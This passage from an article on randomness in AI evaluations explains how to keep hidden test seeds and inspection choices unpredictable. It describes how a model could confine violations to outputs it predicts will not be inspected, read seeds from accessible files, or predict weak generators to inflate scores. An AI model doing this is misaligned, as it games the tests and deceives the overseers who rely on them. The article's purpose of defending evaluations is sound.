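Hidden test inputs usually need full protection, because predicting them correctly raises the score directly and many agents can run code and make several attempts. The evaluator should draw a fresh seed after the model or its submission is final, and keep both the seed and the generator outside the agent's environment. When a submission is timed over repeated runs, as in the GPU MODE contests, each run needs new inputs.

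Prediction would be even more useful to a model if an evaluator inspected only some of its outputs. Suppose the evaluator inspects each output with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, and 60 outputs contain a violation. The probability that the inspections miss all 60 is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. If the model could predict which outputs the evaluator would inspect, it could raise that probability to 100% by confining its violations to the others.

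The evaluator should use a cryptographically strong generator to choose which outputs to inspect, and should choose only after the outputs are final. Inspecting every twentieth output covers as much of the work as a random 5% sample, but the model could predict which outputs will be inspected. If the model can learn which outputs were inspected in the past, an ordinary PRNG could also become predictable over a long series.

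### Noise in robustness certificates and private data

Random numbers can also fail because they have the wrong distribution. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) studies an attacker who can tamper with the generator that a safety test uses.

The test was randomised smoothing, which estimates how much someone would have to change an input, such as a photograph, to make a classifier give a different answer. The evaluator adds random noise to the input thousands of times and counts the classifier's answers. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the method certifies that no change smaller than

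R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

will alter the most common answer. Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers under noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.32. If faulty noise made these probabilities look like 0.99 and 0.01, the radius would appear to be 0.58, although the classifier had not changed.

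Dahiya and colleagues altered NumPy's default generator in three ways that distorted the noise, and tested the effect on 500 small images. The crudest alteration made all the noise positive and inflated the certified radius by up to 81 times. It inflated the radius by more than half for 28% of the images that kept the same predicted class. Of the two alterations that were hardest to detect, one inflated the radius by up to 18 times, and by more than half for 9% of these images. The other inflated it by up to 6 times, and by more than half for 7%.

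Such errors matter because the certificate no longer rules out harmful changes. Dahiya and colleagues cite earlier tests on another image collection, in which searching up to 1.5 times the certified radius found an input that fooled the classifier 17% of the time, and searching up to twice the radius found one 53% of the time.

This attacker didn't need to predict anything, so a generator that passed the next-bit test would not have been enough to protect the certificate. Programs typically convert a generator's uniform output into normally distributed noise in a separate step, and an attacker could tamper with that step even if the generator is strong. Dahiya and colleagues therefore want machine learning standards that check the final distribution, particularly since ordinary statistical tests can miss tampering. They also mistakenly describe NumPy's generator as cryptographically secure,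 but it is the PCG whose state researchers recovered from 64 outputs in 2020.

#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy needs noise that is both accurate and unpredictable. It lets an organisation publish statistics while limiting what they reveal about any one person. A publication method M satisfies it if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

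Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

A small ε means that one person's record barely changes the probabilities. For a simple count, the organisation can achieve this by adding random noise, typically about 1/ε in size.

Suppose a hospital has 40 patients with an illness, adds noise of 3, and publishes 43. Anyone who can predict the noise can subtract it and recover the 40. If the true count rises to 41 after one new patient arrives, they can tell that the new patient has the illness. The formula's guarantee fails even if the noise has exactly the right distribution.

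Simson Garfinkel and Philip Leclerc of the US Census Bureau estimated in 2020 that protecting that year's census would take about 90 terabytes of random numbers. They rejected the Mersenne Twister and planned to use a generator based on AES instead.

A strong generator doesn't guarantee privacy by itself. According to Dahiya and colleagues, Ilya Mironov discovered in 2012 that standard ways of producing the noise broke the privacy guarantee, because computers' rounding of fractions distorted the noise's distribution. Another team later found that the time a program took to draw its noise could reveal information about it.

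### What repeated scores reveal

Even random hidden items become less secret each time the evaluator reports a score on them. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the evaluator reports how many answers were correct. There are 101 possible scores, so each score reveals at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. The correct answers contain at most 100 bits, so 16 scores could in theory be enough to determine them all. Real scores reveal less because some are far more likely than others, but an agent with hundreds of attempts can still learn a lot about the answers.

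A short seed makes this leak more serious. Five scores can convey up to 33 bits, which could be enough to identify a 32-bit seed if the agent knows how the program makes the items. Thirty-nine scores might contain enough information to identify a 256-bit seed, but the agent couldn't find it by exhaustive search.

In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed that using hidden data to build a classifier can inflate its score on that data. They simulated 10,000 records with 10,000 attributes each and labeled every record at random, so no method could be expected to predict the labels correctly more than half the time. But when an analyst used both the training data and the hidden data to select 500 attributes, the resulting classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the hidden data.

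Their remedy gives the analyst less information. If the scores on the training data and the hidden data are close, the analyst receives only the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the hidden data. If the difference exceeds a slightly randomized threshold, the analyst receives the hidden score with noise added. With this remedy, the reported accuracy in the simulation stayed close to the true 50%. The use of noise comes from differential privacy, so an agent that could predict the noise could undo part of the protection.

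In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a simpler method for public rankings. The ranking shows a competitor's new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A competitor who makes many small, random changes therefore learns little about which ones helped. The method needs no random numbers, but it hides real improvements smaller than the margin.

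These methods are most useful when items are limited, for example when experts have written the questions. If evaluators can generate items at will, it is simpler to let agents practise on one set and calculate their final score on another generated from a fresh seed.

### Reproducibility and secrecy

A fixed seed lets evaluators replay a failure and compare models on the same items, which can make the comparison much more precise. Suppose two models' scores each have a standard deviation of 3 points across sets of items, and the scores have a correlation of 0.8. If the models are tested on different sets, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(9 + 9), or 4.2 points. If they are tested on the same set, it is √(9 + 9 − 14.4), or 1.9 points. An evaluator using separate sets would need five times as many items to get the same precision.

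The evaluator can use one secret seed for each round of tests and publish it after the round ends. Other researchers can then regenerate the test exactly if the evaluator also publishes the generator and the version of the program that made the items. The next round needs a new seed because a published seed is useless for hidden tests.

This arrangement has two drawbacks besides the need to rerun older models in each round. Outsiders can't replay a result they doubt until the seed is public. Someone also has to store the seed safely, because if it is lost, the round can't be reproduced unless the evaluator saved the items.

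The extra computation a cryptographically strong generator needs is rarely a good reason to use a weak one in a test. Dahiya and colleagues describe custom cryptographic generators that take several thousand instructions per number. At 5,000 instructions per number, one processor core would generate a million numbers in a few seconds. Training can need far more numbers, which explains why machine-learning software favours speed. PyTorch, a widely used library, generates random numbers by encrypting a counter with a cipher that its designers deliberately weakened for speed. That may be sensible for training, but not for secret test items.

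### What changed in 2026

AI models produced several results in 2026 that made people ask whether cryptographically strong generators were still strong. One concerns the theory of hard problems, and another concerns the cipher AES.

#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy conditions each involving three of the variables. Trying all possible values takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero.

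The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the new algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from less important factors, its running time is

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms had base 2, the exponent for 1,024 variables would be about 1.05n, so the algorithm would save no time. For 2^100 variables, far more than any computer could store, the exponent would be about 0.66n. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's actual settings that it performs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

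Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods people already use to solve such problems in practice.

The refutation doesn't break the next-bit test either. The hypothesis was about the hardest instances of 3-SAT, while a generator has to be hard to predict for a typical random seed. So even if the hypothesis had been true, it would not have shown that any generator was secure. An attacker could write the search for a 128-bit AES key as a 3-SAT problem, but the formula would have thousands of variables, so an algorithm would need an exponent far smaller than the number of variables to beat a direct search of the 2^128 keys.

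A proof that P equals NP would be a much greater threat. It would mean that any problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently. One-way functions could not exist, and no generator could pass the next-bit test. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow advised readers in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to expect AI to settle it soon. A month earlier, Fortnow had admitted failing to foresee that AI models would be finding proofs within five years.

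#### The attack on AES

The AES result is closer to what evaluators use. One of NIST's standard generators uses the seed to make a secret AES key, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with it, and outputs the results. Predicting the next output from the earlier ones would mean finding a weakness in AES.

AES encrypts data by repeating a scrambling step called a round. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has 10 rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presents a new attack by Claude Mythos Preview on a version with only 7. Earlier attacks on 7 rounds store intermediate results in a huge table, and at one stage they have to try 256 values and look up each one. Claude found a way to calculate a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but after further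 improvements the attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

The attack is still far from practical. It takes about 2^89 operations, and the attacker must first get 2^105 messages of their choice encrypted with the secret key. An evaluator who draws a billion blocks of random numbers from an AES generator uses about 2^30 encryptions. A model that saw every block would have only 1/2^75 of the data the attack needs, and it couldn't choose what the generator encrypts. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) reports a complete run of the attack only on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. A test on the 7-round cipher recovered all 50 test keys, but it skipped the two parts of the attack that need too much computation to run.

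Claude made faster progress on LEA, a less studied cipher designed for small devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher remains unbroken, but the speed of this advance is a good reason to choose a thoroughly studied cipher, use all its rounds, and avoid generating secrets with weakened ciphers, such as the one in PyTorch's generator.

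Linux generates its random numbers with the ChaCha20 cipher. Anthropic reports that Claude sped up attacks on Salsa20, a closely related cipher, by a factor of less than 10.

#### What cryptographers expect

Symmetric ciphers such as AES require both sides to share a secret key first, while public-key methods do not. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green called the AES result a modest improvement on work from 2013. Green argued that symmetric ciphers are deliberately messy and that more intelligence alone probably won't break them. Public-key methods need a neat mathematical structure, which gives AI models more to exploit.

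By October, Green had become more pessimistic and warned that AI might vastly outperform people at attacking both kinds. The security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed in a short reply, *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (2026), citing the large safety margins that cryptographers build into their designs. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (November 2026), he again judged public-key methods more vulnerable than ciphers and hash functions. He also pointed out that designers can easily strengthen a symmetric cipher by adding rounds or lengthening its key.

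The most recent findings are harder to judge because the details are secret. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use, but said there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their unreleased models had helped find weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the affected systems. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and urged a faster move to those standards. Since the standards replace public-key methods, the weaknesses are probably in such methods.

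In November, Anthropic also shared a new quantum attack on problems related to lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new post-quantum standards. CIRG is a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack would need far more computation than known attacks to break the current standards. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers.

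Evaluators can largely avoid this uncertainty when they generate test items, because a strong generator needs only a symmetric cipher or a hash function. Blum and Micali's original generator, by contrast, relies on the difficulty of calculating discrete logarithms, as do some public-key methods. Its security proof offers assurance only while that problem remains hard. AES, a symmetric cipher, has no comparable proof, but its full version remains unbroken after 25 years as a standard.

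A test seed also has to stay secret for much less time than a medical record or a diplomatic message. Once the evaluator publishes the seed, a later break of the cipher can't affect that round of tests, and the next round can use a different generator.

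## How can the strength of evaluation randomness be checked?

An evaluator can run statistical tests on a generator's output, trace where each seed came from and who could have read it, and compare a model's scores on old and new seeds. Statistical tests are the best known of these checks, but they reveal the least about predictability. They use only the generator's output, so they can't show whether a model has information that would let it predict that output.

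### What statistical tests measure

A statistical test measures one feature of a sequence and calculates how unusual the result would be if the numbers were truly random. NIST's collection of 15 such tests, known as SP 800-22, typically takes a million bits at a time. Its simplest member, the frequency test, checks whether ones and zeros are about equally common. It adds 1 for every one and subtracts 1 for every zero. If the total for n bits is S, the test calculates

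P = erfc(|S| / √(2n)),

where erfc is a standard function that converts the imbalance into a probability. P is roughly the chance that a truly random string would be at least as unbalanced, and a string usually fails if P is below 0.01. docs.rs' *rng-entropy 0.5.0*, a free software version, refuses to run the test on fewer than 100 bits.

The toy generator x → (5x + 3) mod 16 gets the best possible result on this test. Written as four binary digits each, its numbers begin 0111 0110 0001 1000, and two full cycles give 128 bits. Every value from 0 to 15 appears twice, so exactly 64 bits are ones, which makes S = 0 and P = 1. The string would have failed only with 79 or more ones, or with 49 or fewer.

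Another test counts runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same bit. For example, 01110110 has five runs. A string of 128 random bits with equal numbers of ones and zeros should have about 64 runs, and the toy generator produces 65. This gives a P of 0.86, so the generator easily passes again, even though the second half of the string is a copy of the first.

Other tests would detect the repetition in a longer string. L'Ecuyer and Simard's *TestU01* presents a much larger software library of classical and newer tests. According to university lecture slides, also titled *TestU01*, the library contains more than 160 tests, and the Mersenne Twister fails several in its BigCrush battery. The slides add that PCG's designers also used the library, but this did not make PCG unpredictable.

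Good generators sometimes fail too. With a threshold of 0.01, a truly random string fails any given test about 1% of the time. If the 15 tests were independent, it would fail at least one about 14% of the time. Evaluators therefore test many strings, and NIST expects at least 980 out of 1,000 to pass each test.

### Insecure generators that pass

If an evaluator runs an AES-based generator with a key printed in the benchmark's documentation, the output will pass statistical randomness tests, but anyone who reads the documentation can calculate it. Saarinen (2022) explains in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* that standard cryptographic algorithms pass these tests even without a secret seed.

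Saarinen also found that many of the example generators described in SP 800-22 pass the tests despite being insecure. One compares the previous bit with the bit 127 places back and outputs 1 if they differ. Anyone who has seen 127 bits in a row can calculate all the others. Another squares a 512-bit number, divides by a prime and outputs the whole remainder, so each output determines the next.

The squaring generator is statistically biased. Its prime is about 0.6 × 2^512, so the first bit of an output is 1 only about 16% of the time. The tests don't seem to detect this, probably because it mainly affects one bit in every 512.

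A generator can also pass statistical tests after deliberate tampering. Dahiya and colleagues altered NumPy's generator to distort a robustness test, then ran SP 800-22 on the altered versions. With a million bits per string, the frequency test detected even the two subtlest alterations, and only about 300 of 1,000 strings passed. But the pass rate fell significantly only when strings were longer than 100,000 bits, and NIST's recommended minimum for this test is 100 bits.

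A small bias is easier to distinguish from chance in a longer string. If 50.15% of a generator's bits are ones, the expected imbalance is 0.03 standard deviations in 100 bits, 0.3 in 10,000 and 3 in a million. The frequency test rejects a string when the imbalance reaches about 2.6 standard deviations.

Dahiya and colleagues then converted the output of the two subtlest alterations into normally distributed noise and ran a normality test on 5,000 values. One altered generator passed this test too (P = 0.045).

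Failed tests should also be checked, because they can come from errors in the experiment. In the same experiments, the Mersenne Twister failed the frequency test on all 1,000 strings, which is implausible for a generator with such evenly spread output. An error in saving the numbers, such as padding 32-bit outputs with zeros, could explain the failures.

### What the standards now recommend

Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010), who wrote the current version of NIST's statistical test suite, SP 800-22, state that "statistical testing cannot serve as a substitute for cryptanalysis". Saarinen wanted NIST to withdraw the document because developers kept using the tests as a substitute anyway. NIST (2022) decided instead to revise it and to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. NIST's *News & Updates* for late August to early December 2026 lists no draft of the revision, so the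 2010 text still stands.

NIST's guidance on building secure generators is in a separate series, SP 800-90. Part A specifies generators that use hash functions or block ciphers such as AES, and does not include NumPy's PCG. Part B covers entropy sources, and Part C explains how to combine them with generators.

The final version of NIST's *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions* (Part C, 2025) describes four types of random bit generator. One gets its starting value from a separate device. Another has its own entropy source available on demand, and a third uses its source continuously. The last is a chain of generators on the same computer, much like a benchmark program that seeds its generator from the operating system.

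NIST is revising Part A. Its *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2025) proposed adding a generator that uses SHAKE, a hash function with output of any length. The work was still in progress in April 2026, according to *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs)* (2026), an entry in the ICMC conference programme.

In a proper assessment, according to Saarinen, cryptographers try to prove that anyone who could break the generator could also break a well-studied cipher or hash function. Programmers then run a known-answer test, which feeds the software fixed inputs and compares its outputs with published correct ones. For a physical source, engineers build a mathematical model of how the device produces entropy and check the device's raw measurements against it. They need the raw measurements because later processing can make a poor source look random.

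Most evaluators can leave checking the physical source to the operating system's developers, but they can easily run a known-answer test themselves. It would have exposed Dahiya and colleagues' alterations without needing a million bits of output, because a single changed number is enough to fail the test. It would miss tampering that starts after the test or happens only on another machine.

### Tracing each draw to its source

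A known-answer test shows that the generator works as designed, but a model that can read the seed can still predict the output. To check for this, the evaluator has to trace each random choice to its generator and seed, and list everyone and everything that could have read the seed before the test ended.

A hypothetical programming test shuffles 200 tasks and generates data for each. The shuffle takes its seed from a settings file, and the data generator, written by another programmer, uses the task number as its seed. The agent can open the settings file and see the task number, so it can predict the order and the data, even though the test's documentation may truthfully describe both as randomly generated.

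A check should include a search for copies of the seed in logs, older versions of the code and the list of running commands, and for copies of the generator's state. If an evaluator saves a virtual machine and starts two tests from the same copy, both may begin with the same random numbers.

Such a review can miss that someone read the seed if they left no trace. It also relies on the evaluator's own account of how they chose the seed.

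#### The lesson of the NIST curves

For years, anyone could check the hashes behind the NIST curves, but not how the NSA had chosen the curve seeds.

A hash adds no assurance about a test seed if the evaluator first publishes the hash with the results, because the evaluator could have tried ten seeds and kept the one on which a favoured model did best. If a model's scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten will on average be about 4.6 points too high.

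An evaluator who uses a familiar seed such as 42 could still have chosen the test for its result. In the announcement of the bounty, Valsorda discusses "rigidity", the idea that a designer who states the goals and makes only obvious choices has no room to aim for a weak result. Valsorda considers it overrated because reasonable people disagree about which choice is obvious. For example, an evaluator with eight familiar seeds, two common generators and four natural ways to order the items can choose from 64 innocent-looking tests.

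Evaluators should also record any seed or item they discard, and the reason. When Valsorda reran the program behind the curves, it turned out to have rejected any curve whose order (roughly its number of points) had more binary digits than the prime p, a rule that the standard did not mention. Even that rule doesn't explain the suitable candidates that the program skipped.

### Commit and reveal

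Commit and reveal makes it much harder to choose a convenient seed. The evaluator publishes a fingerprint of a secret value before the test and the value itself afterwards. The fingerprint is a hash, and since finding a second value with the same hash is infeasible, the evaluator can't replace the secret later. A version for AI tests could work as follows:

1. The evaluator draws a 256-bit secret seed s and publishes its hash. The evaluator also publishes the program that will make the items, the number of items, and the source and exact time of a future public random value.
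2. The developer fixes the model and publishes a hash of its weights or of the submitted program.
3. The public random value r appears at the announced time.
4. The evaluator hashes s and r together to get the test seed, t = H(s, r), then draws the items with a cryptographically strong generator and runs the test.
5. The evaluator publishes s.
6. Anyone can now check that s has the hash published at the start, recalculate t and generate the same items.

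A small example shows why the method needs both values. Suppose t is (s + r) mod 16, with s = 9 and r = 14. The sum is 23, so t is 7, and starting from 7 the toy generator produces 6, 1 and 8. When the evaluator commits to 9 without knowing r, all 16 values of t are equally likely, so no choice of s is better than another. A developer who knows r but not s also faces 16 equally likely values of t. But if the evaluator knew r before choosing s, it could pick the s that gave the t it wanted.

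The secret seed has to be long even though only its hash is public. An agent could hash all 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds and look for a match, which takes a modern graphics processor a few seconds.

Commit and reveal can't show that the evaluator kept s from the developer. It also provides less assurance when a model runs on the developer's own servers, because outsiders can't confirm that the weights that produced the answers match the published hash, and the servers receive the items as soon as the test begins.

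An evaluator can also refuse to publish the seed s after an unwelcome result, or commit to ten seeds and reveal only the most convenient one. A public, dated list of all commitments would show which seeds were never revealed. Readers should treat a test as unverified if the evaluator never publishes its seed.

#### Randomness beacons

The public value r must be one that neither the evaluator nor the developer can predict or influence. A randomness beacon is a service that publishes such values on a schedule. NIST's beacon publishes 512 bits every minute, with a time stamp and a digital signature. Each release includes the previous one's output, which makes it hard to alter an old value unnoticed. Each release also includes a commitment to a random number that will go into the next one.

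Users still have to trust NIST not to pass on values early. They also need to specify the exact minute in advance. An evaluator who may use any value from a given day can choose among 1,440, which gives about 10.5 bits of freedom.

The beacon drand reduces the need to trust a single operator, because a group of companies, universities and other organisations runs it. A minimum number of members must cooperate to produce each value. A smaller group can't predict the value, and no member can change it, because the method allows only one valid value per round. However, if that minimum number colluded, they could secretly calculate future values.

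This design also avoids a weakness of simpler joint schemes, in which one party can spoil the draw by refusing to reveal its number. Suppose two laboratories commit to secret numbers that together determine which of two tests they will use. The laboratory that reveals second can calculate the result before revealing its own number. If it dislikes the result, it can claim a technical fault and force a restart, which raises its chance of getting the test it wants from 1/2 to 3/4.

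Carrying on without the missing number doesn't help, because the second laboratory could then choose between the result with its number and the result without it, and its chance would again be 3/4. In drand, the other members can finish the calculation, and the value is the same whoever takes part.

#### Dice in election audits

US election officials also use public random numbers. In 2017, Colorado became the first state to hold statewide risk-limiting audits, which compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count. After the counties submit lists of their ballots, people at a public meeting roll a ten-sided die 20 times, and the digits become the seed. A published program, which anyone can rerun, hashes the seed with 1, 2, 3 and so on, and converts each hash into the position of a ballot to inspect.

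Twenty rolls provide about 66 bits of entropy. That would be rather short for a secret seed, but this seed doesn't need to be secret, because the lists are fixed before the roll, when a cheat doesn't yet know which ballots the officials will inspect.

An AI evaluator could use the same procedure to choose which finished outputs to inspect. Dice alone are less suitable for choosing hidden test items, because an agent with internet access might find the seed during the test. Mixing in a secret value, as in commit and reveal, solves this problem.

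Dice have weaknesses too. A die may be loaded, and without a rule for dice that fall off the table, officials could use a dispute to get another roll. Randomness is also lost if officials don't record the order of the dice. Valsorda calculates that a throw of 20 ordinary six-sided dice carries about 51.7 bits of entropy, assuming each die has its own place in the sequence. If officials recorded only how many of each number came up, there would be 53,130 possible results, or less than 16 bits.

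### Comparing scores on used and fresh seeds

The evaluator can also look for signs that a model has benefited from predictable items. The simplest way is to test the same fixed model on items from used seeds and on items from fresh ones. If it answers a proportion p₁ of n₁ used items and a proportion p₂ of n₂ fresh items correctly, the gap and its approximate 95% margin of error are

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

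Suppose a model gets 82% of 400 used items right and 74% of 400 fresh ones. The gap is 8 points, with a margin of error of 5.7, so the true gap is probably between about 2 and 14 points. With only 100 items in each set, the margin would be 11.4 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 3,300 items per set.

This calculation treats the items as independent. If each seed produces 100 similar items, 400 items come from only four seeds, and the real margin of error is much larger. The evaluator should then calculate an average for each seed and compare those averages.

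A gap may also mean that the fresh items are harder. Evaluators can check this by giving both sets to a reference model that has never seen the used seeds. If it scores 70% on the used items and 69% on the fresh ones, the first model's gap is 7 points larger than the reference model's. But this comparison combines the uncertainty of four scores. With 400 items per set, its margin of error is about 8.6 points if the errors are independent, so the result is no longer convincing. Reducing the margin to 7 points would take about 600 items per set.

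A better method is for the evaluator to draw all the seeds at once before training, assign half of them at random to the set that models will practise on, and withhold the other half. Any difference in difficulty between the halves is then due to chance, and the margin of error already allows for it.

#### When the gap is zero

If a model shows no gap between its scores on old and fresh items, it is less likely to have memorised the old ones, but this doesn't rule out that it exploits a pattern in the generator that holds for every seed. For example, the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin would have shown no gap on fresh levels with the coin in its usual place. An agent that reads each new seed from an accessible file, or calculates a weak generator's state from its outputs, would also show no gap.

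To detect these abilities, the evaluator has to change more than the seed. The table lists four experiments, all using items the model has never seen.

| Change to the test | What a lower score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Fresh seeds instead of used ones | The model remembered items or knew the old seeds |
| Seeds moved to a place the agent can't read | The agent had been reading them |
| A cryptographically strong generator instead of an ordinary one | The model had been predicting the ordinary generator |
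| A different program for making the items | The model had relied on a pattern in the old items |

The first three changes should leave the items about as difficult as before, so a clear fall in the score is good evidence. For the second change, the new seeds must also be too long to guess.

The fourth change is harder to interpret because a new program may make more difficult items. Changing one feature at a time helps, as when Langosco and colleagues moved only the coin, but the evaluator has to think of the right feature. For example, new random data would not have exposed most of the graphics programs that failed on held-out configurations, because they broke on sizes and settings that the seed did not control.

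### Training a predictor

An evaluator can look for predictable draws without using the model under test. Li and Zeng propose training a transformer on a generator's output and measuring how well it predicts the next numbers. The evaluator should test the predictor on seeds that were not in its training data.

Small advantages over guessing take many bits to detect. Over 10,000 random bits, the accuracy of guessing has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 52% would be strong evidence of a pattern, while 50.5% could easily be chance. An advantage of 0.1 percentage points would reach three standard errors only after about 2.25 million bits.

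A failed prediction is weak evidence of security, especially if the same predictor also fails on a generator with a known weakness.

The method is more useful when the evaluator applies it to finished items as well as raw random numbers. The evaluator gives a predictor only information that shouldn't help, such as an item's position in the list, its file name, its length and the previous answer, and tests whether it can predict the correct answer. In the experiment with edible and poisonous mushrooms, even a very simple predictor would have detected that the answer always alternated. This check works whatever generator produced the items, but it can detect patterns only in the features the evaluator includes.
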